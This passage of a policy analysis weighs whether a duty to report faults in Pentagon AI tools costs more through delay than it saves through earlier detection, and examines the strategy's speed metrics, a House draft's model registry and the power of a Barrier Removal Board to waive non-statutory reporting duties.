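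Whether delay does more harm than undetected faults depends on the numbers, and nobody has published good ones. Suppose a new tool saves ten lives a month, and a reporting duty delays it by a week, which loses about 2.3 lives. Suppose also that some tools have a hidden fault that kills one person a month, and that reports cut the time to find it from a year to a month, which saves 11 lives. The duty is then worth having if more than about one tool in five has such a fault. If fewer do, the advocates of speed are right. But if the duty causes no delay, its only drawbacks are the staff time it takes and unnecessary suspensions, and it is worth having even when serious faults are fairly rare.

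Frequent updates make faults more likely. If each update has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, a tool updated twice a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such fault in that year. With monthly updates, the chance is 46 per cent. Monthly updates also bring repairs sooner, if the supplier knows about the fault. At that pace, an office with a seven-week backlog would be opening reports about versions that had already been replaced.

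The strategy also depends on information from users, and calls for "gathering feedback within days not years" and for quick cycles in which failure speeds up learning. An analyst's report about lorries in dust is this kind of feedback. But the AI office's task under the strategy is to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to rank many of them by speed and impact. The required measures do not include the number of faults found or the time taken to repair them. Officials competing on speed have little reason to look for faults, unless the faults are bad enough to show up in the mission figures.

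Section 1512 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft, which became section 1523 in June, would turn part of the strategy into law. Its framework for putting new models on shared platforms sets the same 30 days as a goal rather than a deadline, and must comply with existing testing rules. The framework also includes continuous monitoring and a registry of each system's version history and performance, which would help the recipient of a fault report. An official could use the registry to find out in minutes whether the lorries began to appear after an update.

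The framework covers only platforms that serve several parts of the department, so a specialised launcher tool might fall outside it. The AI office would have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, but not how long it takes to withdraw one. Congress could add that measure in a single line, which would give the office a reason to withdraw systems quickly as well as deploy them quickly.

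The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan that safety work speeds up adoption, because troops will not rely on a tool they distrust. GAO quotes this argument as the reason for having Responsible AI. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence that reporting slows adoption.

The January strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in statute. If a project was running late, the board could waive a duty to report AI faults that existed only in a Pentagon directive, but not one that Congress had written into law.
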